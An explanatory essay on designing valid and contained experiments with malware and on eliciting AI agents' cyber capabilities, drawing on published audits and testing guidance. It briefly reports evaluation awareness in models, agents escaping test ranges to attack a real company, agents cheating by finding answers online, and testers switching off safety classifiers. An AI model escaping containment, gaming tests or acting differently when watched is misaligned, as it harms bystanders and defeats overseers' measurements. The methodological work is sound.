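# Validity and containment in experiments with dangerous software

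## What makes an experiment with dangerous software hard to design?

In an experiment with dangerous software, researchers run a program that could do harm, under conditions they control, to learn what it does or could do. Much of this work concerns malware, which is software written to damage computers, steal from them or use them without the owner's permission. Security researchers run malware to build detectors, trace how it spreads and learn how its operators control it. A newer branch tests AI agents for harmful abilities, such as breaking into computers. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work towards a goal over many steps.

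Testers often run such tests with the model's safeguards off. A model sold to the public usually refuses dangerous requests, and it may also have a safety classifier (a filter that blocks dangerous requests or outputs). A test with these safeguards on would mostly measure the safeguards, so testers have to remove them to find out what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

### A spam bot and an AI intruder

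Suppose researchers have a copy of a bot that sends spam. A bot is malware that puts an infected PC under remote control. The researchers want to know how much mail it sends and what the mail contains. They put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running untrusted software, typically a virtual machine that they can wipe afterwards. Each execution of the bot is called a run.

A spam bot that is completely sealed off may well do nothing of interest, because the addresses and text of its messages come from a command-and-control server, the remote machine that gives malware its instructions. Neugschwandtner, Milani Comparetti and Platzer, in *Detecting Malware’s Failover C&C Strategies with SQUEEZE*, describe this remote control as fundamental to modern malware campaigns and note that operators routinely keep spare servers in case somebody takes one down. Researchers therefore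 have to let some traffic out. Their egress policy, the set of rules that pass, block, redirect or alter outgoing network traffic, might pass the bot's requests for instructions and redirect its spam to a dummy mail server that accepts every message and delivers none.

Suppose testers ask an AI agent to break into a cyber range, a simulated network that people build to practise or measure attacks. The agent starts with a command line on one machine, and its task is to read a file on a protected server elsewhere in the range. The same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the testers need many attempts, called runs. Their result is the share of runs in which the agent reads the file.

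A low success rate is hard to interpret. The agent may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it muddled instructions, too little time or a broken tool. Capability elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and a reassuring result means little without it. The egress policy, which governs outbound network traffic, is also hard to set. Human intruders look things up and download tools as they work. An agent needs Internet access to do the same, but that access also lets it reach other people's computers.

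### Four goals

The vocabulary for judging experiments with dangerous software comes from psychology and education. Donald Campbell defined internal and external validity in 1957, and in 1963 Campbell and Stanley used the two ideas in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* to assess 16 designs for research on teaching. They used internal validity to mean whether the treatment made a difference in the particular experiment, without which the experiment is uninterpretable. External validity concerned which other populations, settings and measurements the effect extends to, a question they thought nobody could ever answer completely. They also warned that the two often conflict, because a design feature that strengthens one may weaken the other.

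In 1979, Cook and Campbell divided internal and external validity into four types, as Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) recount in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*. Statistical conclusion validity now covered whether the supposed cause and effect vary together, and internal validity covered whether one causes the other. Construct validity covered the inference from the particular things a researcher measured to the general concept they stand for. External validity still covered whether the result holds for other people, places and times.

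Shadish and colleagues add that validity is a property of inferences, not designs. Their example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to subtle cues from the people around him about when to start and stop. Hans did tap out the right answers, but the inference that he could do arithmetic was wrong.

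Dumitras and Neamtiu (2011), in *Experimental Challenges in Cyber Security*, apply a similar fourfold scheme to malware studies, with content validity (all the relevant data in, all the irrelevant data out) in place of the statistical kind. Fine distinctions of this sort earn their keep when a researcher compares a treated group with an untreated one. But many experiments with dangerous software have no treatment in that sense. They count what a bot sends, or how often an agent gets in, and for these a coarser division into internal and external validity is easier to work with. Transparency and safety bring the number of goals to four:

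- Internal validity is the degree to which a result is due to what the experiment set out to measure and not to a flaw in its design. This is broader than Campbell and Stanley's version and takes in much of construct validity. If the agent fails because the file server in the range had crashed, the result says nothing about its skill.
- External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the experiment. If the agent succeeds in a range where nobody is watching for intruders, the result may be perfectly sound for that range and still be a poor guide to a company with a security team.
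- Transparency is disclosure sufficient for others to judge an experiment and repeat it.
- Safety means that the experiment harms no one outside it. The means to that end is containment, the measures that keep the software under test from affecting anything outside the experiment.

Transparency affects both kinds of validity, because outsiders cannot find a flaw in a set-up they cannot see. Dumitras and Neamtiu go further, arguing that results nobody can verify independently have no external validity. That seems too strong, because a secret result may generalise even though nobody outside the laboratory has good reason to believe it.

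### The cornerstones of 2012

Malware researchers arrived at a comparable list from their own failures. In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (2012), Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues explain that methods that had worked well in their laboratory sometimes did much worse in the real world. They traced the causes and wrote 19 guidelines under four headings, which they call cornerstones. They also checked 36 published papers and found frequent lapses. The cornerstones correspond roughly to the four goals, as follows.

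| Cornerstone | Some of what the guidelines ask for | Nearest goal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct datasets | Remove legitimate programs from the malware samples; monitor from a level of the system that the malware cannot tamper with | Internal validity |
| Realism | Use relevant malware; consider giving it Internet access; evaluate on computers in everyday use | External validity |
| Transparency | State which samples ran, when, on what operating system and with what network connection | Transparency |
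| Safety | Deploy containment policies and describe them | Safety |

A malware family is a group of samples that share code and behaviour, and one family may include a great many samples that differ only superficially. Researchers who build a malware detector train it on some samples and test it on others. If they split the samples at random, members of one family can end up in both sets, so the detector is tested on close relatives of samples it was trained on. In their guideline on malware families, Rossow and colleagues see no harm in this if the aim is to recognise further members of known families. If researchers claim that the detector catches types of malware it has never met, Rossow and colleagues want them to keep each family entirely in one set.

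They file this rule under correct datasets, but it concerns generalisation at least as much. A score from a random split can accurately measure how well the detector recognises known families, but it is a poor predictor of performance on new ones. Whether this is a failure of internal or external validity depends on what the researchers said they were measuring, as one would expect if Shadish and colleagues are right that validity is a property of inferences.

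Several guidelines on realism protect the result inside the laboratory as well as outside it. Under one, researchers should supply suitable stimuli, since a keylogger (malware that records keystrokes) shows little if nobody types, and justify the length of a run, since malware often does more when it has more time. A researcher who stops too early and reports that a harmful sample is harmless is wrong about the sample tested. The same error can occur when a bot is tested without a connection to its command-and-control server.

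Some of the transparency guidelines call for analysis as well as disclosure. Rossow and colleagues want authors to work out why a detector succeeded, because one that flags hundreds of infected machines may be relying on an artefact, a trace of the test environment that entered the data. They also want authors to describe the network connection, which can affect how malware behaves. In the Waledac botnet, a network of infected PCs, machines that shared an Internet address behind a router mainly sent spam, while machines with their own public address relayed traffic for the others. Two laboratories with different network connections could have run the same sample and described what looked like two different programs.

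The safety cornerstone has one guideline. At a minimum, researchers should redirect spam and attempts to infect other machines, and detect and suppress denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. They should also discuss how these measures affect the fidelity of the experiment, which links safety to validity.

In *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*, Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021) require a sound experiment to be valid, controlled and reproducible, but their criteria do not include preventing harm to outsiders. They count realism as a condition of external validity and treat transparency as a guard against false assumptions about the data. Their test environment is a simulated company network with scripted attacks, which poses much less danger to outsiders than live malware on an open connection.

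### A subject that reacts, and bystanders who did not agree

Most of the goals so far would suit any experimental science, but this work differs partly because its subject may react to the laboratory. Campbell and Stanley described the same difficulty in schools, observing that weighing an iron bar does not change it, whereas pupils who know they are in an experiment start guessing what the experimenter wants. They called this problem "reactive arrangements", and their remedy was to make the experiment look like an ordinary school day. They admired a study of written comments on examination papers in which, as far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 students realised they were in an experiment.

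Software can also react to being tested. Dumitras and Neamtiu report that attackers increasingly write malware that behaves differently inside a virtual machine, where a careful researcher is likely to run it. An AI model may show evaluation awareness, which means it judges, correctly or not, that it is being tested. Campbell and Stanley listed reactive arrangements as a threat to external validity only. Malware that reacts can do more damage to an experiment, since a sample that stays inactive in the sandbox may leave the researchers with no record of the behaviour they meant to study.

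A mistake can also harm people who never agreed to take part, whereas a poor teaching method harms, at worst, the pupils in the study. A spam bot with faulty limits on its outgoing traffic sends real mail to strangers and may infect their computers. An agent with a route out of its test range can attack a real company, as several agents under test did in 2026. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Practical Containment for Measuring Modern Malware Systems* that researchers must let malware communicate across the Internet to see how it behaves, but must also stop it from harming anyone there. They complained that their colleagues often treated containment superficially and sometimes ignored it.

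Validity and containment conflict. The more a sandbox resembles an ordinary computer with an ordinary network connection, the fewer signs of a sandbox the software can react to, but the more harm it can do if something goes wrong.

### Fred Cohen's viruses

The conflict has existed since the field began. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes trials that Cohen began in November 1983 as a doctoral student at the University of Southern California. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Cohen wanted to show that a virus could take over a shared computer, and how fast.

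Cohen hid his virus in vd, a new program that displayed the computer's file structure as a picture, and offered the program to users on the system's bulletin board. The computer ran Unix and was in heavy everyday use. When someone ran vd, the virus ran first. Cohen measured the time until the attacker held every right on the system. In five trials it was always under an hour, with an average under 30 minutes and a minimum under five. Even users who knew about the attack caught the virus. Each infection took less than half a second, so nobody noticed the delay.

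The design had good internal validity because Cohen deliberately avoided exploiting programming errors in the operating system. A successful attack would therefore show a weakness in the security policy, which let users share programs freely, rather than a quickly fixable bug. The design also had good external validity, at least for that machine, because real users were doing their usual work on it.

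As a precaution, Cohen carried out every infection by hand, and the virus did no damage and only reported back. It left traces so that it could not spread undetected. He kept the code in separate encrypted segments to prevent misuse and disinfected the files afterwards. Because of the manual step, the takeover times are for a virus assisted by a person, and one running by itself might have been quicker or slower. Cohen records consent from the systems administrators but not from the users.

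Once Cohen announced the results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on the system, even a plan to add monitoring that could have tracked viruses. He then spent months negotiating for trials on other systems and offered to let the security staff supervise everything, but the security officer would not read his proposals, and the trials were refused. Cohen put this down to a "fear reaction". His paper does not give the administrators' own reasons, but they had just watched an ordinary user take over their machine. Five years later, Cohen told the Los Angeles Times, in *A University Professor's 'Startling' Experiments Began It All*, that most people who try one such experiment become afraid to try another, and that this had happened to him too.

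Cohen argued that a ban stops only the people who can be trusted to obey it. His argument is persuasive for the monitoring, which put nobody at risk, but weaker for live viruses, because even a trustworthy experimenter can make a mistake with them.

The work that administrators did allow in 1984 was safer but taught Cohen less about real use. In July he had two weeks on a Univac 1108 whose security rules followed the Bell-LaPadula model, which is designed to keep secrets from people with lower clearance. The machine ran nothing else, and every account on it existed for the experiment. After 26 hours of computer time, he showed about ten people a virus that spread from a lower security level to a higher one. This proved that the model permitted such an attack, but because the machine had no ordinary users, he could not measure how fast a virus would take over a working system.

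In August Cohen got permission to measure how users of another Unix machine shared programs. He used the records to estimate how a virus would spread, without releasing one. A few users accounted for most of the sharing. The monitoring missed some routes a virus could have taken, so he warned that the estimated attack times were unrealistically long.

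## What goes wrong inside malware experiments?

Cohen wrote his own virus, so he knew exactly what he was testing. Most malware researchers know much less about their samples, which they collect by the thousand, often from public services where anybody can upload a suspicious file and see what it does in a sandbox. They can make mistakes both in choosing the samples and in recording what the samples do.

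Rossow and colleagues address these mistakes in the six guidelines they group under "correct datasets". To find out how common some of the problems were, they obtained 44,958 distinct samples submitted to one large public service in January 2011 and ran a random 10,670 of them on a Windows XP virtual machine with Internet access. A run typically lasted at least an hour, but they stopped it if the sample showed no network activity in the first 15 minutes.

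### Harmless programs among the samples

People upload files to a public sandbox because they are unsure about them, and some of the files are legitimate software. Researchers need legitimate software to measure how often a detector raises false alarms, but if they count it as malware, a detector that correctly ignores a harmless program appears to have missed a malicious one. Rossow and colleagues suggest collecting samples in a way that keeps legitimate programs out, removing them afterwards, or using only samples from known malware families.

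To estimate how many of the 44,958 samples were harmless, the researchers compared the samples with two lists of known software and found 2,027 matches. One list also included malicious programs, so they examined 100 of the matches by hand and judged 78 legitimate. They also looked up the matches on VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, and found that no product had flagged 67.5% of them. They applied this lower proportion to the 2,027 matches and estimated that at least 3% of all the samples were harmless. Their maximum was 33%, the share of scanned samples that none of the 44 products on VirusTotal had flagged.

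The lower figure may be too low because it leaves out any harmless program that was on neither list, and the upper one may be too high because it treats malware that all 44 products missed as harmless. But even 3% could reverse a close comparison between two detectors. A perfect detector would ignore the harmless programs in such a collection and so appear to catch between 67% and 97% of the malware, while a useless one that flagged every file would appear to catch 100%.

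### A few families with most of the samples

Researchers usually tell samples apart by their hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. If anything in the file changes, so does the hash. Polymorphic malware alters its own file as it spreads, so a single family can contribute thousands of samples that do the same thing but have different hashes. Removing samples with duplicate hashes leaves all of these in the dataset.

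Rossow and colleagues sorted their samples into families using names from three antivirus companies. Based on Kaspersky's names, almost 80% of the samples belonged to 10% of the families.

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 malware samples from 100 families, and ten families account for 8,000 of the samples. If a detector catches every sample from those ten families and none from the other 90, its detection rate is 80% across all samples but 10% when averaged across families.

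In general, the two scores are:

- score by sample = the sum, over all families, of (the family's share of the samples × the detection rate for that family);
- score by family = the sum of the detection rates for all families ÷ the number of families.

A detector's 80% score can be correct even though the detector fails on nine families out of ten, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell. Rossow and colleagues therefore ask authors to discuss whether an imbalance between families affected their results and, if it did, to balance the families as far as possible.

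*Challenges and Pitfalls in Malware Research* (Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, 2021) argues that balancing malware families equally introduces its own bias, because no known environment faces every family equally. In Brazil, for example, banking malware dominates, so a detector meant for Brazilian users should do well on it. A test that gives every family the same weight could make that detector look worse than a general-purpose one that would protect those users less well.

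This objection is sound, but it doesn't justify counting by sample. The number of different files in a family is a poor measure of how many computers the family attacks, since a polymorphic family produces new files whether or not it attacks new computers. If the ten dominant families in the example made up 30% of the attacks on a company, the detector would stop 30% of those attacks. Neither score gives that figure, and to calculate it researchers need to know which malware the company encounters. Botacin and colleagues found only seven papers on defences that discussed how the mix of families in the data related to where the defence was meant to be used.

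### Relatives in the training data

Imbalance also makes it easy for a detector to pass a test on malware it has, in effect, already seen. For claims about new types of malware, Rossow and colleagues require each family to appear in either the training set or the test set, but not both. A random split hardly ever meets this requirement.

In the example above, the 90 smaller families have about 22 samples each. Suppose the researcher trains the detector on a random 80% of all the samples and tests it on the rest. A test sample from one of the smaller families would have no relatives in the training data only if all 21 of its relatives were also in the test data. The chance of that is about 0.2 to the power of 21, or two in a quadrillion. The dominant families are larger, so for practical purposes every test sample has relatives in the training data. A detector that recognised only those 100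 families could therefore score 100% on this test and still miss every sample from the next family to appear.

Time can cause a similar leak. A detector installed in March can only have learned from malware found by March. If researchers mix several years of samples and split them at random, they train the detector partly on malware that is newer than some of the samples they test it on. They can avoid this by training on older samples and testing on newer ones, which requires reliable dates.

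Malware samples are hard to date reliably. Botacin and colleagues report that many collections don't record when a sample first appeared, and some researchers use the date somebody submitted it to VirusTotal instead. That date shows when people noticed the sample, which may be long after its author released it. The error matters most in studies of how quickly a detector becomes outdated, because an old sample with a recent date makes the detector appear to keep up with new malware better than it does.

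### Monitors that the malware can reach

A rootkit is malware that hides by altering the operating system. If the researchers' monitoring program runs inside the same operating system with the same privileges, the rootkit can alter what the program records. The recording may then look complete even though it lacks the most important behaviour.

Rossow and colleagues recommend putting the monitor where the malware can't change it, for example in the software that runs the virtual machine. Researchers who have to monitor from inside the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, can at least record when a sample loads a driver there, so that they know which recordings to distrust.

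### Traces of the laboratory

Artefacts are harder to deal with because even an accurate recording can contain them. Many kinds of malware send their operators information about the computer they infect. In a sandbox, this information describes the sandbox. For example, about one in five samples from the Katusha family sent the Windows user name to their command-and-control server.

If researchers train a detector on such recordings, it may learn to classify traffic containing that user name as malicious. It would then do very well on other recordings from the same sandbox, where every infected machine has that user name, but fail on real computers, where hardly any do. The detection rate alone wouldn't reveal this problem, so Rossow and colleagues ask authors to explain why a detector succeeds.

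The researchers searched their own recordings for four easily recognised details: the sandbox's public Internet address, the hardware address of its network card, the Windows user name and the exact version of Windows. In 34.7% of the active malware families, at least one sample sent at least one of these details unencrypted.

Some of the four are more misleading than others. Anyone running the same edition of Windows XP would have had the same version number, so a detector that relied on it would have worked on some real computers and failed on those with other versions. But the 34.7% covers only details that are easy to search for. Limited bandwidth in the laboratory changes the timing of all network traffic but leaves no text to search for. Containment can also affect the recordings, since some malware changes its behaviour when researchers redirect its traffic.

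### Samples that did nothing

A recording can also be useless because the malware never became active. Of the 10,670 samples that Rossow and colleagues ran, only 4,235 (39.7%) showed any network activity. The rule of stopping after 15 minutes probably lowered this figure slightly, because a sample that waited half an hour would have counted as inactive. Some samples may also have been harmless programs or malware that didn't need a network.

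Network activity did not guarantee that the malware worked, either. Of the 22 families with at least five samples that tried to communicate over the web, 14 included samples whose requests all failed. Other samples had reached a sinkhole, a server that security organisations use to take over a botnet's traffic, so the researchers were recording exchanges with defenders. At least one sinkholed address appeared in 15% of runs of the Sality family and 5% of runs of the Virut family.

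Dead samples also distort detectors' scores. A detector has not necessarily failed if it misses a sample that did nothing malicious, and if it flags the sample, it may have recognised only failed attempts to connect. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding whether a run has worked. Botacin and colleagues found that none of the papers on defences that used sandboxes gave such a rule or reported the share of samples that had run properly. They praise a study of network traffic that left out every sample without a successful look-up of an Internet address. Although this requirement is modest, readers can see how the study decided which samples to exclude.

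The choice of sandbox can change the outcome considerably. For *SoK*, a review of how researchers use sandboxes, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues ran 1,471 samples from eight malware families in two set-ups. They left one at its default settings and made the other look like a computer in use, with installed programs, 280 fake documents, saved passwords and simulated mouse and keyboard activity. They then checked each run for files, system settings and network connections known to be typical of the family.

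On average, 4.5 times as many samples made malicious network connections in the prepared sandbox as in the default one. In the Agent Tesla family, 47.5% of samples did so in the prepared sandbox and none did in the default one. But 72% of BlackNET samples crashed in the prepared sandbox, partly because software they depended on was missing.

However, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the preparation, because the two sandboxes were different products that monitor malware in different ways. The prepared one was VMRay, which is commercial, and the default one was Cuckoo, which is free. A cleaner design would have run the same product with and without the preparation.

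### Malware traffic added to normal traffic

The sixth guideline concerns a common way of testing detectors that monitor a network. Researchers record traffic on a real network, perhaps on a university campus, add malware traffic recorded in their sandbox, and see whether the detector can pick it out. This is convenient because they know exactly which traffic is malicious.

The inserted traffic differs from the rest in ways unrelated to malice. It comes from a network with a different speed and different delays, and usually from a machine that nobody is using. A detector that counts how many packets a computer sends per hour might separate the two kinds of traffic perfectly just by telling one network from the other. On a real infected computer, both kinds of traffic pass through the same connection, so this difference would disappear.

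The campus traffic can also cause errors, because it may already contain malware. Rossow and colleagues found eight papers that used university networks only to count false alarms, although their detectors should also have found any real infections there. If researchers assume the network is clean, they will count a correctly detected infection as a false alarm. Two papers in the survey avoided inserted traffic by placing sensors in large networks and looking for real infections. This takes longer and raises privacy questions, but it tests whether the detector can find the infections it is meant to find.

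### A survey of 36 papers

To see how often researchers made these mistakes, Rossow and colleagues surveyed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences on computer security and cryptography and found 14 such papers, all from four of the conferences. They chose the other 22 arbitrarily from less prestigious venues.

The researchers turned their guidelines into 25 criteria, which they ranked by importance before analysing the results. Two researchers assessed every paper, and a third decided when they disagreed. They relied on what each paper and its references said and did not contact the authors, because reviewers normally can't either. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases and applied each criterion only where it made sense. For example, they did not require the removal of harmless programs when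 a paper used only samples already known to be malicious.

The results for the six guidelines on correctness were as follows.

| Guideline | Papers to which it applied | Share that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmless programs from the malware | 9 | 44% |
| Balance the families | 13 | 54% |
| Keep families separate in training and test data | 8 | 0% |
| Monitor with higher privileges than the malware | 36 | 75% |
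| Discuss artefacts and biases, and reduce them if necessary | 36 | 28% |
| Avoid adding recorded malware to real traffic | 7 | 29% |

At least nine of the 36 papers had clear problems with the most basic requirements of correctness. Five of them mixed sandbox recordings with real traffic, and two reported new findings about malware from a public collection without removing the harmless programs.

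The median paper tested its method on eight malware families. Five papers used only one, and the largest number was 745. Some papers reported a large number of samples but didn't name the families. Because samples are distributed so unevenly across families, readers can learn little from a sample count about how widely a method works.

Rossow and colleagues considered ten of the 25 criteria essential. Only one paper met all the essential criteria that applied to it, and 58% missed three or more. The papers did particularly badly on safety. Of the 28 that should have used containment, 20 (71%) didn't describe any, and in two the researchers said they had deliberately gone without it.

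These figures show what the papers reported, which is not always what the researchers did. A team that removed every harmless program but forgot to mention it would have failed that criterion. Rossow and colleagues accept this and say that missing a criterion doesn't prove an experiment was badly flawed. Silence about containment is especially ambiguous, because careful laboratories may fail to describe it just as careless ones do. This doubt doesn't apply to the five papers that mixed traffic, because they describe doing it.

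Papers at the leading conferences did no better overall on the essential criteria. More of them tested detectors on real networks, but these tests often used the mixed traffic that the guidelines warn against. Rossow and colleagues concluded that the problems affected the whole field and that stricter peer review had not prevented them.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it covers 14 papers from leading conferences and 22 others that the researchers picked arbitrarily. It also omits the criterion on artefacts, which the researchers ranked as desirable but not essential. Half of the 14 papers met that criterion, compared with only about three of the other 22, judging by the percentages for the whole survey. The leading conferences therefore do seem to have been better on one of the problems most likely to produce a detector that works only in the laboratory.

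Rossow and colleagues mention deadlines, page limits and the difficulty of noticing some of the problems as reasons the lapses were so common. They also saw mistakes spread from one paper to another as researchers reused existing malware collections, along with any flaws in them, and copied methods that had drawn no objection in earlier papers.

### Did practice improve?

Botacin and colleagues conducted a much larger audit, reviewing 491 malware papers from 2000 to 2018, chosen from the most cited at eight leading venues. They identified 20 common pitfalls, several of which match the mistakes that Rossow and colleagues had described. For instance, public malware collections still contained legitimate software and corrupted files, and none of the papers described removing them.

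They also found that only 15 papers on defences, about 10%, explained whether and how the researchers had checked their supposedly harmless programs for malware. Researchers often download these programs in bulk from app stores and popular websites, where some may carry malware. Many of the downloads are also installers, which mostly unpack files and copy them into folders. A detector tested on installers may therefore learn to tell malware from installation rather than from the programs people use every day.

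About 23% of the papers relied on antivirus results to identify samples or compare detection rates. This is often the only practical way to label a large collection, but the results then depend on products whose methods are secret. If an antivirus company puts two unrelated families under one name, every count of families based on its labels will be wrong, including those in the 2012 measurements.

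The median number of samples per paper grew over the years, and more papers used millions. Botacin and colleagues are unimpressed by this growth and suspect that reviewers had started to judge new work by the size of earlier collections. They contrast one study that treated 900,000 samples as enough to map all malicious behaviour with another that used more than a million just to train a detector. The median was 10,000 samples for Android and 72 for Linux because there was less Linux malware to collect, so reviewers should not expect the same number from both.

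Malware papers clearly improved at including a threat model, a description of what a defence protects and which attacks it should withstand. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an experiment has tested the right thing. Botacin and colleagues found no explicit threat models in papers from 2000 to 2006, but about half the papers had one by the end of the period they studied.

Reporting on sandboxes remained poor. Alrawi and colleagues studied 84 papers, the most recent from 2021, and found that fewer than 40% documented their analysis parameters, such as the running time and number of runs for each sample. Many of the papers that gave a running time listed one between two and six minutes without explaining why. Safety or ethics came up in 46% of the papers on detecting malware, 35% of those on observing its behaviour, and none of those on malware that evades analysis.

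These last figures don't show that researchers have become more careful since the survey of 2012, in which only about a fifth of the applicable papers described containment policies they had used. Mentioning safety or ethics is much easier than describing containment, and several of the 36 papers in the earlier survey are also among the 84. The larger audit can't show a change either, because it combines papers from before and after 2012 for most of its pitfalls. To find out, somebody would have to apply the 2012 criteria to a new set of papers, which neither audit does. Both audits also describe the detectors of an earlier period, so their percentages shouldn't be taken as a measure of current detectors.

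Reviewers' accounts give some reason to doubt that researchers had adopted the guidelines. VUSec's *Threats to Validity and Relevance in Security Research* is a list of common mistakes that the research group of Herbert Bos, one of the 2012 authors, compiled in 2019 or later. It repeats several of the guidelines on correctness almost word for word, because the group kept writing the same comments on the papers it reviewed. The group admits making several of the mistakes itself, and fears that reviewers will stop objecting to anything that "everybody is doing". Such criticism can be unwelcome. The group's paper on errors in measuring the performance of security systems was rejected everywhere, often in harsh terms, before a conference accepted it in 2019.

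The supply of well-labelled malware improved. Plohmann (2022), in *Classification, Characterization, and Contextualization of Windows Malware*, complained that academic studies had often used either a few outdated families or huge collections of unlabelled samples. He presented Malpedia, a collection of 3,469 samples from 1,136 families that he and his collaborators had verified by hand. It has about three samples per family, so no polymorphic family can dominate the collection, and it covers far more families than the eight in the median paper of the 2012 survey.

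Malpedia is mainly for static analysis, which means studying a program's code without running it. Researchers who run the samples may find the command-and-control servers gone. The collection gives rare and common families similar weight, so researchers can use it to measure how many kinds of malware a detector recognises, but not how many attacks it would stop.

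## Does a capability test measure what an AI model can do?

A malware sample that does nothing in a sandbox may be harmless, or it may have lost contact with its server. Testers of AI agents face a similar doubt when an agent fails. Genuinely breaking into a cyber range's file server shows that an agent can do it, but failing shows only that it couldn't do it with the instructions, tools and time the testers gave it.

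A capability test gives a lower bound on a model's ability. The agent's success rate in the test can be far below the best rate that anyone could get from the same model in any practicable set-up. It can exceed that best rate only by chance, because the testers' set-up is itself one of the practicable ones. The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. An agent that finds the answer on the Internet can have a high success rate without having the skill being tested.

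The people who rely on these tests often want an upper bound on what a model can do. A company about to release a model wants to know that it can't help a criminal break into a bank, and no number of failed runs proves that. The testers have to argue separately that nobody else is likely to get much more out of the model than they did.

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on who might misuse it. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, wrote guidelines for measuring the abilities that someone could reach with a moderate amount of extra work. Thieves could retrain a stolen model, and if a developer sells access to the public, some users will find clever prompts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, adds in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) that attackers differ in technical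 skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A test score may therefore be a fair estimate of what a lone amateur could do with a model, but far too low for an intelligence agency.

### The choices that move a score

Testers have to decide which safeguards to switch off. OpenAI reports that AISI disabled the cyber classifiers in its range tests to measure the models' underlying capability. Even with the classifiers off, the model itself may still refuse a request. Some refusals can look like incompetence, such as when an agent does part of a task and suggests that somebody else finish it. METR treats refusals as false failures, since a little fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) would probably remove them.

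In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union published joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They ask testers to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice, but concede that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals. Testers have to look for these refusals in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did.

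Prompts and tools also affect how well a model performs. AISI's techniques include prompting the model to plan, giving it access to a command line, and having several copies of it criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

An agent also needs a scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. In February, METR (2026) found no statistically significant difference in performance between its general-purpose scaffolds and the commercial coding products Claude Code and Codex, which critics suspected would make models look better. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex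 in 14.5%.

This answers the specific criticism fairly well, but it doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant. The commercial products are designed for use with a person present, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Giving every model the same scaffold may therefore favour one of them. The International Network advises testers to grade all models the same way, but to let prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

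The computing budget limits how long an agent can work. Testers usually set it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. METR gave Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per run. The score with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary result barely changed. Without that check, a reader couldn't have told whether the token limit had lowered the score.

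More attempts also raise the score if one success is enough. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. However, this calculation doesn't work for a success rate averaged over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, its average would be 50%, and the calculation would predict a 97% success rate over five attempts. The true figure would be about 66%, because repeating a task that the agent always fails doesn't help.

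AISI gives models five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and reports the average success rate. The chance of at least one success would be more relevant if an attacker could try again unnoticed, but the average is a better guide if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

Fine-tuning goes furthest because it changes the model itself. METR recommends at least enough fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions and use its tools properly. An outside tester who can use the model only through the developer's interface may be unable to do even that. Fine-tuning can also go too far, because a model trained on solutions to the test tasks may have memorised them.

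### Checking that elicitation was adequate

METR's 2024 guidelines divide failures into three kinds. A spurious failure, such as one caused by a bug that cuts off the instructions, has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. A trade-off is a habit that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

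The testers improve the set-up on development tasks and then measure the agent on separate test tasks. In the final test, they may still correct a spurious failure by repairing the fault and repeating the run, or by counting the failure as a success, but they must not correct real failures. METR adds that such corrections should never lower the total score, because a tester could otherwise use them to make a dangerous model look weak.

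This rule prevents one abuse but allows a smaller error in the other direction. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and the testers wrongly classify a fifth of its failures as spurious. If they repeat only those runs, luck alone will raise the score from 50% to 55%. They can avoid this by repeating every run that the fault could have affected, including the successes. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

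Separating development tasks from test tasks has become standard. The International Network lists tuning a set-up on the final test tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guidance recommends three sets with no tasks in common: two to five tasks for exploration, about 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final measurement. With 100 tasks, a team might explore on three, tune on 72 and report the score on the other 25. The percentages are only a starting point, and a team with thousands of tasks could tune on a much smaller share. Tasks that are near-copies of one another should go in the same set, for the same reason that researchers keep malware families together.

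METR now chooses the scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs every test task six times independently. Afterwards it checks for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens. AISI's protocol calls for a baseline, a pilot study and a thorough search for better prompts. Its researchers also report techniques that didn't help, so colleagues don't waste time on them.

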